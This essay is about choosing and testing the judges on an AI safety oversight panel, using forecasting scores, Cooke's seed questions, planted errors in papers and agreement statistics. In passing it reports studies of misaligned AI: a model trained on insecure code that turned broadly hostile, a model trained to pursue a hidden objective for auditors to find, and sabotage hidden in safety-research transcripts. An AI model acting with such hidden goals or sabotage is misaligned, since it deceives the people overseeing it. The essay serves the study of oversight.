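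Listing false results alongside real ones makes it possible to score a vague expectation of strange behaviour. Suppose a list has 20 possible results, of which four are real. One judge thinks models generalise in strange ways and gives every item 60%. A second has no idea and gives every item 20%. A third gives the four real results 50% and the others 10%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.058. The first judge gave the real results the highest probabilities but has the worst score. If the test had included only famous surprising results, the first judge would have scored best.

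The referees' reports on *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* version of the paper, show how hard it is to judge afterwards whether a result was predictable. One referee found it very surprising that training a model on insecure code led it to express hatred of humans. Another wrote in the first round of review that the paper studied "an unexpected generalisation effect", but argued in the second that the effect was not surprising. A 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and colleagues had already found a single direction in models' internal activity that controls whether they refuse requests, so this referee thought that training on a narrow dataset could be expected to undo refusals on every topic.

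Betley and colleagues replied that refusing harmful requests differs from volunteering harmful answers to harmless questions, and that their model trained to accept harmful requests had behaved differently. This seems right, and the control experiment supports it. But the referee knew the result before writing either report, so neither report is evidence of how well the referee could have predicted it.

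### Disputes about the size of the effect

The 20% figure is an average over questions that the team had selected. The second referee objected that the rate was much lower on a set of questions fixed in advance, at around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues answered that they aimed to show that the effect exists, that its exact size depends on the model and the questions, and that later studies using other training data had found rates of up to 40%. Evans (2025), in a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, reported a substantially stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1.

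The measurement itself is also disputed. According to *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, the small model Qwen3-4B scored as misaligned under the usual evaluation even after training on several ordinary, harmless datasets. If the evaluation counts some harmless answers as misaligned, a small rate means little without a comparison. Here the comparison is the original team's secure-code model, which scored about zero.

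A sealed test should have separate questions on whether an effect exists and how large it is. Someone who expected some misaligned answers, but no more than 5%, would have been wrong about GPT-4o on the selected questions and right about most of the other models on the questions fixed in advance. Unless the organiser names the model, the questions and the threshold beforehand, forecasters who disagreed can all claim to have been right.

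### Who predicts results well in the social sciences

Sealed predictions are useful for choosing a panel only if some people are consistently better at making them than others. Social scientists have studied whether this is true on a much larger scale than alignment researchers have.

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of an experiment in which about 10,000 online workers had pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. The experts saw the average results for three conditions, then forecast how hard people had worked under 15 other incentives, such as a higher rate of pay or a comparison with other workers. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual experts. Citations, academic rank, field and experience with this kind of experiment were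 unrelated to accuracy.

Experts as a group were more accurate than students and online workers at predicting how effective each of the 15 incentives would be, but they were no better at ranking them. The ranking matters more for a panel deciding which of several proposals to support. DellaVigna and Pope also found that accuracy on some questions helped identify people who did well on the others, including non-experts who beat the experts.

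DellaVigna later helped set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers post a study and collect forecasts before anyone knows the result. In 2025 he and the economist Eva Vivalt analysed 100 projects posted there between 2020 and 2024. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, and expertise in a study's field didn't make them more accurate. More confident forecasters were less accurate, but in the 2018 experiment they had been slightly more accurate, so a selector should probably ignore confidence. The most important result for a selector is that forecasters who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others, though the people on the platform varied more in background than forty experienced researchers would.

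Predicting whether a published finding will replicate is even closer to a panel's work, because the forecaster must judge whether someone else's evidence is sound. In replication markets, researchers trade contracts that pay out if a new team reproduces a finding. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues combined data from four such projects, covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction that the finding will replicate, the markets were right 73% of the time. A survey of the participants before trading was right 71% of the time. A selector needs the survey, because a market price doesn't show which participants were right, and loses little accuracy by using it.

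### Predicting AI research

The results for AI research are less encouraging. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 natural language processing researchers and assigned five to each of five topics, one of which was alignment. Most had published on their topic. The researchers judged 45 pairs, spent about nine minutes on each judgment, and reported whether they had already read about either method. Each group's majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs overall, no better than chance.

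Wen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the judgments would have been if they had kept only the most accurate expert on each topic. The result was 60%, but they chose the best experts using the same pairs they scored them on. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people tossing coins would be right about 69% of the time on average. The real experts' answers overlapped slightly, which lowers that figure, but 60% is still no evidence that any of them had skill. Nine pairs per topic are also far too few to show that they had none.

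Mathematically complex but ineffective methods often misled the experts. A panel reading proposals from AI systems could have the same problem, since these systems can produce elaborate mathematics very easily.

Wen and colleagues trained an AI system on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up papers. It was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs, seven more than the experts' majority vote. That lead is only about 1.5 standard errors if their mistakes were independent, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the system was right 77% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that specially trained small models could match or beat the strongest general models at a similar task, though it didn't establish that their predictions help anyone choose better ideas. A selector could give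 such a system the same questions as the candidates and look for people who are right where it is wrong, since a panel is supposed to catch what AI systems miss.

Other tests suggest that the difficulty depends on the question. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people who read a packet of evidence about 100 AI-related advances answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. In *SciPredict* (2026), which covers the natural sciences, experts predicted only about 20% of experimental outcomes correctly. However, they knew which ones they could predict, and were right about 80% of the time on the questions they rated most predictable and about 5% of the time on those they rated least predictable.

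This second ability may be the more useful one for a panel. A member who recognizes that nobody could know a result without running the experiment will prevent some bad decisions. Scoring probability forecasts measures this ability, because someone who admits ignorance is penalized less than someone who is confidently wrong. Yes-or-no answers, like those in the test by Wen and colleagues, don't measure it.

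People close to an experiment can still predict its results poorly. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found that small groups of researchers, each including the person running the experiment, often failed to predict the results of six AI safety experiments.

METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools found a similar problem among people judging their own work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Before the results, economists predicted that AI would shorten the work by 39%, machine learning experts predicted 38%, and the developers predicted 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. A prediction of no change would have been off by 19 points, while both groups of experts were off by almost 60. After finishing, the developers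 still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

In February 2026, METR reported that newer data pointed towards a speed-up, but said it couldn't trust the estimate because many developers were unwilling to do some tasks without AI. The forecasts of the 2025 trial were still wrong, since they were about particular developers using particular tools. But the newer data make the trial weak evidence about who understands AI coding tools in general, because one surprising result can reflect the conditions of the experiment as much as the forecasters' understanding.

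### Ratings of ideas before and after testing

A panel also has to decide which ideas to fund before anyone has tried them. Most studies of this only compare reviewers' opinions of proposals that nobody carries out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 ideas, 19 written by experts in natural language processing and 24 by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Reviewers had already rated the proposals without knowing who wrote them. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, also unaware of each idea's source, rated the finished projects on the same ten-point scales.

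| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the projects were carried out, reviewers rated the AI ideas clearly higher than the human ideas. Afterwards the AI ideas scored lower on every measure, though with only 43 projects this reversal could be chance. The AI ideas' scores also dropped more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is much less likely to be chance. So reviewers who had only the proposals overrated the AI ideas by almost two points out of ten on effectiveness, while their ratings of the human ideas were about right on average. An oversight panel would mostly be reading AI proposals, so it would make this kind of error.

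For individual ideas, ratings before and after the work was done were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about the AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. The first reviewers may still have had some skill, because there were few ideas, different reviewers judged the finished work, and their ratings were noisy too, all of which would weaken the correlation.

The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Many of the first reviewers had rated an idea on the assumption that it would work, and one said that a score depended entirely on how the experiments turned out. They also paid little attention to the design of the experiments, whereas reviewers of the finished projects noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measurements and high computing requirements. A selector testing candidates should therefore ask how likely an idea is to beat a named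 existing method by a stated margin, rather than how promising it is.

Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for each completed idea and $115,000 for all 43, before computing and reviewers' fees. Experienced alignment researchers would cost much more, but AI agents can make small experiments cheaper. The prediction test in *TasteVal* used 1,173 experiments that its automated system had run.

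### Building a verified record in alignment

Anthropic's August 2026 study, which compared AI systems with 28 human researchers on ten known alignment failures, suggests how to build a record of this kind for alignment. Benchmarks and auditing tools measured how much each idea reduced the failure, so nobody had to decide by argument whose idea was best.

The study mainly tests whether people can produce ideas. A researcher who invents a working fix might still be unable to tell which of five other people's methods would work. To test that, the organiser would collect all the proposals before any experiment starts, remove the names, and ask candidates who hadn't written any to estimate how much each proposal would reduce the failure and whether it would damage the model's other abilities. Mixing human and AI proposals would also show which candidates overrate AI ideas, as the reviewers in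 Si and colleagues' study did.

One round of such a test would not be enough to reliably tell apart judges of similar skill. Suppose the organiser picks three pairs of proposals for each of the ten failures and asks which proposal in each pair will work better. A judge who is right 70% of the time will get three more of the 30 pairs right, on average, than one who is right 60% of the time, but the standard deviation of that difference is about 3.7 pairs. The expected gap would reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors after about six rounds.

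The organiser should also have some of the lowest-rated proposals tested, since a panel otherwise seldom learns that it turned down a good idea. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas to researchers without regard to how the ideas had been rated. In an alignment test, if a candidate gave a high probability to a proposal that everyone else rejected, and the proposal worked, that would be strong evidence of independent judgment.

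A record of predictions covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. A proposal might lower the benchmark score by teaching the model to recognise the benchmark, and a candidate who predicted the lower score would get credit despite missing the real problem. A second test that neither the inventors nor the candidates have seen would catch some of these cases. The organiser can ask candidates to predict that result separately, and the panel probably needs those who correctly predict which proposals will score differently on the two tests.

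## Testing judges on questions with known answers

A selector can't score a sealed prediction until the experiment finishes, but can score candidates the same day on questions whose answers are already known, though not to the candidates. Risk analysts call these seed questions. Their best-known scoring method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Scientists and engineers have used it when data are too sparse to answer a question directly, for example to assess the danger from the volcano on Montserrat, the causes of food-borne disease and the safety of nuclear plants.

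### Cooke's classical model

Experts answer both the questions the analyst needs answered and seed questions with known answers from the same field. TU Delft's *Questions of interest and calibration questions*, a lesson in an online course on the method, explains that seed questions usually come from official data that are not public.

For each question, the expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Suppose a seed question is what percentage of a model's answers graders marked as deceptive in an unpublished experiment. An expert who answers 10, 25 and 60 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 10, a 50% chance that it is below 25, and a 5% chance that it is above 60.

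The three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The analyst counts where the true values of the N seeds actually fell and calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where sₖ is the observed proportion in range k and pₖ is the expected one. The sum is the relative entropy, which is zero when the proportions match exactly and grows as they move apart. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Analysts read it from the chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (four proportions that must add up to 1). A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 is very bad.

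Suppose the expert answers 20 seeds. If the true values fall 1, 9, 9, 1 across the ranges, they match the expected proportions exactly. If they fall 5, 5, 5, 5, the relative entropy is 0.5 ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.25/0.45) ≈ 0.511, and multiplying by 40 gives 20.4.

| True values in the four ranges | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
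| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

The expert in the last row gave 90% ranges that contained the true answer only half the time, and the score leaves little doubt that they were overconfident. Milder overconfidence is harder to detect. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the true answer 70% of the time will typically get counts like 3, 7, 7, 3, which a well-calibrated person could also get by bad luck.

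An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke added an information score.

Information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), averaged over the seeds

Here rₖ is the share of the question's scale that range k covers. The scale is the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, plus 10% at each end. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, an expert who says 5, 50 and 95 gets an information score of 0, because those numbers spread the probability evenly. Saying 20, 40 and 60 scores 0.56, and saying 30, 40 and 50, a range half as wide, scores 1.15.

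An expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. Suppose 2, 8, 8 and 2 of the true values fell in Eva's four ranges and her information score is 0.56, while 4, 6, 6 and 4 fell in Farid's and his is 1.15. The products are 0.35 for Eva and 0.007 for Farid, so Eva gets 98% of the weight even though Farid's information score is about twice hers. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions. To set the cut-off, the analyst tries different values and keeps the one that gives this average the best combined score on the seed questions. Some practitioners instead set it low enough that everyone keeps some weight.

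A selector who wants five people rather than an average can rank candidates by the same scores, but the ranking would differ from one based on the Brier score. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke compared two imaginary forecasters who each gave the probability of rain on 1,000 days, with 100 forecasts at each of ten levels from 5% to 95%. Rain fell exactly as often as the first forecaster's probabilities implied, while for the second it never rained when the forecast was below 50% and always rained when it was above. The second forecaster gets the better quadratic score, which is the Brier score on another scale, and Cooke took this as a warning against such scores.

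For choosing a panel, the example supports the opposite conclusion. An engineer who puts the stated probabilities straight into a safety calculation needs them to be correct. But a selector can adjust the second forecaster's underconfident probabilities, just as they can adjust Dan's overconfident ones, and would want someone who can perfectly tell wet days from dry ones. Cooke's score is therefore most useful to a selector as a check for serious overconfidence.

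### Whether seed scores predict anything

In an early comparison of 45 studies, Cooke's weights outperformed equal weighting of the experts in 44, but the analysts had tested the weights on the same seed questions they used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out this flaw and adds that the comparison measured performance with the method's own formula, calibration times information.

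In a fairer test, Robert Clemen removed one seed question, set the weights with the rest and tried to predict the missing answer. Performance weights won in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against his method. For example, if one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, they deserve equal weight after five heads and five tails, and their average gives tails a 50% chance. If one of the tails is removed, the expert who favours heads looks four times as credible as the other, so the weighted average gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. A removed head would also get only 32%.

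In the 13 studies with enough seed questions, Cooke instead split the questions in half and tested the weights set on each half against the other. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set weights on every possible 80% of the seed questions in 33 newer studies and tested them on the remaining 20%. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights did better in 42, and their combined score was typically 1.63 times that of equal weights.

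That gain came from narrower ranges. On new seed questions, the performance-weighted averages were considerably more informative than the equally weighted ones but slightly worse calibrated, with average calibration scores of 0.43 and 0.54. The benefit also looks smaller for someone who only wants a best estimate. Averaging the experts' middle estimates produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted method. Averaging their full distributions with equal weights produced errors only about 13% larger, so asking experts for ranges helped more than finding out whose ranges were best.

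Bolger and Rowe (2015) argue in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits because it is so hard to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise. Cooke answered that they had ignored the large public record of experts' performance, and Bolger and Rowe replied that only experiments could settle the matter.

Cooke and colleagues have since tested whether experts differ by more than chance. They randomly reassigned each panel's answers to the seed questions 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who each had a mix of real experts' answers. If experts differed only by luck, the real panels would score like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles. Luck alone would produce that result in two or three studies. They estimate that the experts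 had no lasting differences in about a fifth of the studies.

This is good evidence that people who do badly on some seed questions also do badly on others. The differences from the shuffled panels were clearest among the worst scorers, and about three-quarters of the 530 experts scored below 0.05 on calibration. A seed test should therefore be better at finding candidates to exclude than at ranking the best ones. But a lasting habit of giving too narrow a range would alone produce this pattern, so the better scorers didn't necessarily know more about their subject.

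Panels in these studies typically answered only about ten seeds, and removing one of ten can change a calibration score by a factor of two or three. Seeds that share a cause provide even less information. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that the usual score then penalizes well-calibrated experts too heavily, because one surprise can put many true answers outside an expert's ranges at once. In his simulations, a threshold meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

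More seeds don't always solve this problem. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seeds has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent seeds. An alignment test made up of fifty measurements of one company's models could easily reach that limit.

### Seeds and estimates of AI risk

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's method to AI, with language models as the experts. Each model's answers to seed questions determine its weight in a joint answer. Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and resistance to unreliable models, and they helped most when the group included such models. When all the models were strong, a simple majority vote was competitive. A selector who has already narrowed the field to forty capable researchers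 is closer to this last case.

Seeds could also improve estimates of AI risk. A company running a staff survey like the one METR criticised could include seeds about work it has already timed, such as how long a set of tasks took with and without AI. Staff who think AI sped up work that it actually slowed down, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, should have less influence on the company's estimate for the untimed tasks.

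### Errors planted in papers

Cooke's seed questions have numerical answers, but a panel member more often has to read a report and notice what is wrong with it. To test this ability, researchers insert errors into a real paper and count how many a reader finds.

In one such study, reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* received three altered papers on randomised medical trials, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors. *Keep calm and carry on* reports averages of 2.58 to 3.0 for the individual papers, with a standard deviation of 1.9 for the paper with the lowest average.

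From those figures a selector can estimate how much of the difference between reviewers was luck. If all of them had been equally able, with a 29% chance of spotting each error, the standard deviation would have been

√(9 × 0.29 × 0.71) ≈ 1.36

The observed variance was 1.9² = 3.6, and luck accounts for about 1.36² = 1.85 of it. About half of the variation was therefore real, so a selector should treat about half of a leader's advantage as real after one paper with nine errors, and about three-quarters after three papers. Some of the real difference was probably effort, since a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may see no reason to look for eight more, so test instructions should ask for every flaw.

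Tests of this kind are rare. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers 22 randomised trials of ways to improve reviewing, and only two used manuscripts with added errors, perhaps partly because such manuscripts take care to prepare. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a trial with trainee doctors, used five manuscripts with ten errors added to each. The organisers covered several types of study and chose papers from 2004 to 2007 so that the trainees were unlikely to have read them.

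Recent work on computer science and machine learning papers has mostly tested AI reviewers. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an experiment in which Liu and Shah put one technical error in each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found seven. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used 180 errors in machine learning papers. The two best systems found 77% and 81% of them, while two smaller systems built to review such papers found less than 3%.

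In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI review system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

These results can't be compared directly with those of the medical reviewers, who read different papers with different errors. But they suggest that the most useful errors to plant are omissions, since a panel is there to catch what AI systems miss. Many of the worst flaws in alignment research are also omissions, such as a missing comparison. The original emergent misalignment study included models trained on secure code for comparison. A tester could delete a comparison like that from an unpublished report and see which candidates ask for it.

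Litvak didn't count false alarms, but a selector has to, because a reader who objects to everything will find every error. Half the reports in a test should have no planted errors. Suppose a test has ten flawed reports and ten sound ones. Grace rejects nine of the flawed reports and seven of the sound ones. Hiro rejects seven flawed reports and one sound one. Hiro judges 16 reports correctly and Grace judges 12. But Grace misses one flawed report and Hiro misses three, so she is the better choice if approving a flawed report does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That seems likely for a final safety argument, but it may not be true when deciding which early experiments to continue.

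The selector also needs to read the candidates' reasons, since a paper with no planted errors may contain real ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI system to look for mistakes in 2,500 published papers from three machine learning venues. Human experts checked 316 of the alleged mistakes and confirmed 83%, or about 263. A selector could show candidates a mix of the roughly 263 confirmed mistakes and 53 false accusations and ask which are real. Using mistakes that researchers really made would address another gap in Litvak's study, since nobody knows whether planted errors resemble real ones. However, some of the answers could be wrong, because they depend on the experts' judgment.

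### Where alignment seeds could come from

Laboratories' unpublished results probably make the best seeds, because candidates can't have read them and a laboratory can measure the answer before anyone sees the question. Cooke and colleagues found that identifying seeds takes a deep knowledge of the subject, and that having a specialist on the analyst's team helps. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, the team spent longer agreeing on the best seeds than producing them. As with sealed predictions, the laboratory should release a whole batch of results, not only its surprises. Candidates who have worked there would have to skip those questions.

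A selector can use failed replications to test whether a candidate can tell a fragile result from a solid one. The selector would show the candidate a mix of original papers that did and did not replicate, without the authors' names, and ask how likely each effect is to reappear. A failed replication can itself be mistaken, so cases that more than one team has repeated are safer. Withdrawn claims can be used in a similar way, and the selector should pair each with a claim of the same type that has survived. However, the withdrawals worth using are often ones that everyone in a small field has heard about.

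Tests on models with a hidden flaw come closer to the panel's central concern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but couldn't examine its internal workings or training data, did not.

That exercise tests whether people can carry out an investigation. To test evaluative judgment, the organiser could collect written conclusions from many human teams or AI agents, some right and some wrong, and ask candidates which ones the evidence supports. The organiser should include some models with no hidden flaw, since a panel has to recognise those too. A deliberately planted flaw may still be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident in training.

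Conceptual questions rarely have answers that anyone can check, but some questions in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, do. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes DTBench, a test of 407 multiple-choice questions about situations in which someone can predict an AI system's behaviour accurately, or in which the system deals with copies of itself. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote the vast majority of the questions, and Emery Cooper, another specialist, independently checked them all.

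A question of this type might describe two identical systems that must each either keep $1 or give the other $3, and that are certain to make the same choice. It could then ask how much a system ends up with if it gives. The answer is $3, because its copy gives too. Decision theorists disagree about whether this makes giving the rational choice. Cooper and colleagues exclude 130 further questions about attitudes to such disputed choices from their index, which also uses tests of how well models rate arguments and how consistent their opinions are.

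DTBench could show whether a candidate can reason precisely about unfamiliar situations, which matters when a safety argument depends on whether copies of a model would cooperate against their developers. It has little use as an unsupervised test, because Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, answered 98% of the questions correctly and a candidate could ask it for the answers. The most useful questions would be those a strong human gets right and a strong model gets wrong, but Claude Fable 5 missed only about eight.

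### Whether checkable questions resemble the panel's questions

The main objection to all these tests is that skill at judging questions with known answers might not carry over to the questions a panel must decide. A field can answer a question only if it has a method for doing so, and the panel's hardest questions are those for which no such method exists.

Cross-validation can't resolve this objection. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that the quantities analysts want to know are rarely observed, which is why they consult experts. The 42 successes in 49 studies show that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others from the same study, but not whether it predicts performance on the questions the analysts wanted answered.

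Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2021), in *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, weighted experts by their scores on two kinds of seed questions, some relevant to the subject and some from outside it. The two sets of weights worked about equally well. Both beat equal weights on Cooke's combined score but not on calibration. But experts couldn't adapt their knowledge to very different subjects, and good scores on irrelevant seeds didn't accurately predict later performance, so Hemming and colleagues advise analysts who can't find relevant seeds to use equal weights.

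A likely explanation for both findings is that seeds mainly measure how sensibly people express uncertainty, which is a fairly general habit, and measure subject knowledge less well. Knowledge did show in one experiment described in the material-flow paper, where teachers at a technical institution scored better than their students on technical seeds, in both calibration and information. But teachers and students differ in knowledge much more than forty experienced researchers do.

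The form of some questions is also a problem. Cooke and colleagues advise analysts to describe each target question as an experiment that could be done in principle, even if nobody can do it in practice. "Would this model deceive its developers if it controlled their computers?" describes such an experiment, though it is too dangerous to run. "Is this research agenda worth pursuing?" and "Does this safety argument follow from its evidence?" don't describe experiments. A seed test for questions like the last two has to use whole arguments whose flaws are already known, as with the conclusions about models with hidden objectives.

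Even imperfect seeds can narrow the field if poor judges fail them more often than good ones do. Suppose 10 of the 40 candidates would judge the panel's hardest questions well. Nine of those ten pass a test on checkable questions, and so do 18 of the other 30. Passing raises a candidate's chance of being a good judge from 25% to 33%, while failing lowers it to 8%. The selector can exclude the 13 who fail and lose one good judge. But two-thirds of those who remain are still poor judges of the hardest questions, and a higher pass mark won't help if the top scorers are better only at checkable questions.

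A selector can partly test the objection by giving all forty candidates several very different kinds of seed, such as omissions in reports, ranges for unpublished results and conclusions about models with hidden flaws. If the people who do well on one kind also do well on the others, after allowing for luck, it becomes more plausible that they would do well on questions nobody can check. If the scores are unrelated, there is no good reason to think any of them predicts performance on those questions. The selector could then use each score only for panel work that resembles the seeds it came from, and treat the candidates as equals on the rest.

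## Agreement and consistency where no answer is available

Nobody can write seed questions for many of the decisions a panel must make, such as whether a research agenda is worth pursuing. A selector can still observe how often a candidate agrees with other judges and with their own earlier verdicts. Both are evidence of reliability, but a reliable judge can be wrong every time. Under certain assumptions, however, a selector can work out how accurate judges must be to agree as often as they do.

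### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how often AI safety researchers agree about which research proposals are good. They needed human preferences as a reference for testing whether AI models can judge proposals.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted each one. The team added some questions of its own, kept 45, and had the model write new proposals answering them. After several rounds of filtering, three proposals of roughly 250 words remained for each question, or 135 in all.

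Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of an AI model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher). Four of them rated each proposal and reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each question. They first worked alone, spending 90 minutes on every 15 proposals. The four then split into pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for an hour before revising its scores.

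Baig and colleagues then took two proposals that answered the same question and checked whether two researchers preferred the same one. They compared only researchers from different pairs, so that partners who had persuaded each other couldn't raise the agreement figures.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
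| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The researchers' first opinions agreed at close to the 50% rate expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, but it made strong confidence more informative. Before the discussions, confident researchers agreed with others barely more often than unconfident ones did. Confidence may have meant more afterwards because those who were still confident had heard a colleague's objections. Averaging the confident researchers' first scores with their partners' gave 57% agreement, so the conversation itself seems to have added something beyond combining two scores.

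The evidence for this filter is weak. The 68% comes from 65 comparisons, and the rise from 59% is only about one standard error. The filter would also leave a panel without a verdict on most proposals, because only 18% of the comparisons made after discussion involved strong confidence.

To build their test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. The two proposals in a pair could answer different questions. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 available pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten, which left 92 pairs. The reference label for each pair was that one researcher's preference. Other researchers' scores matched the label 77% of the time, though this figure could have been from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the limit removed. On the 50 pairs where a single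 other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Those figures describe the clearest cases and depend heavily on a few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27. The first agreed with colleagues only 62% of the time even when strongly confident after discussion. A high score on the test therefore partly reflects sharing that researcher's taste.

A selector couldn't have used the study to find the best of the ten researchers either. Before discussion, their rates of agreement with colleagues ran from 45% to 61%, but chance could explain that spread. Each rate comes from between 12 and 53 comparisons. Ten equally good researchers would have had rates with a standard deviation of about 9 points by chance, and the actual standard deviation was about 7.

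The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, preferred the labelled proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs. If all 19 had chosen at random, the best would typically have scored about 60% too. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which is some evidence that its score wasn't just luck.

### What an agreement rate implies about accuracy

Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better, and that two judges each pick it with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)² if their mistakes are independent.

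agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = ½ × (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

An agreement rate of 53% implies that each judge is right about 62% of the time, 68% implies 80%, and the 77% on the filtered pairs implies about 87%. If the labels are right only 87% of the time, a perfect judge would score 87%, and an AI model that scored 95% would be copying some of the researchers' mistakes.

When agreement is low, a small error in the agreement rate causes a large error in the estimate of p. Sampling error alone could put the 53% anywhere from about 48% to 58%, so p could be anything from 50%, which is pure guessing, to 70%. The formula has no solution for agreement below 50%, such as the 49% after discussion. It has two solutions for every rate above 50%, because two judges who are each right 20% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 80% of the time.

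A judge who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 70% of the time would also agree on 68% of questions, so a single pair's agreement rate doesn't show which judge is better.

The assumption of independent mistakes causes the most trouble. Each row of this table produces 68% agreement.

| How two judges reach their verdicts | Accuracy of each |
|---|---|
| Their mistakes are independent and every question is equally hard | 80% |
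| They both know the answer to 36% of the questions and guess the rest | 68% |
| They both follow a fashion on 36% of the questions, which is right half the time, and guess the rest | 50% |
| They both apply the same false theory to 36% of the questions and guess the rest | 32% |

The second row is probably closer to real research than the first, because some comparisons between proposals are easy and others are nearly impossible. When difficulty varies and the judges are equally able, the formula gives an upper limit on their accuracy. In the last two rows, agreement comes entirely from a shared habit, and in the last row the judges would be right more often if they reversed their verdicts.

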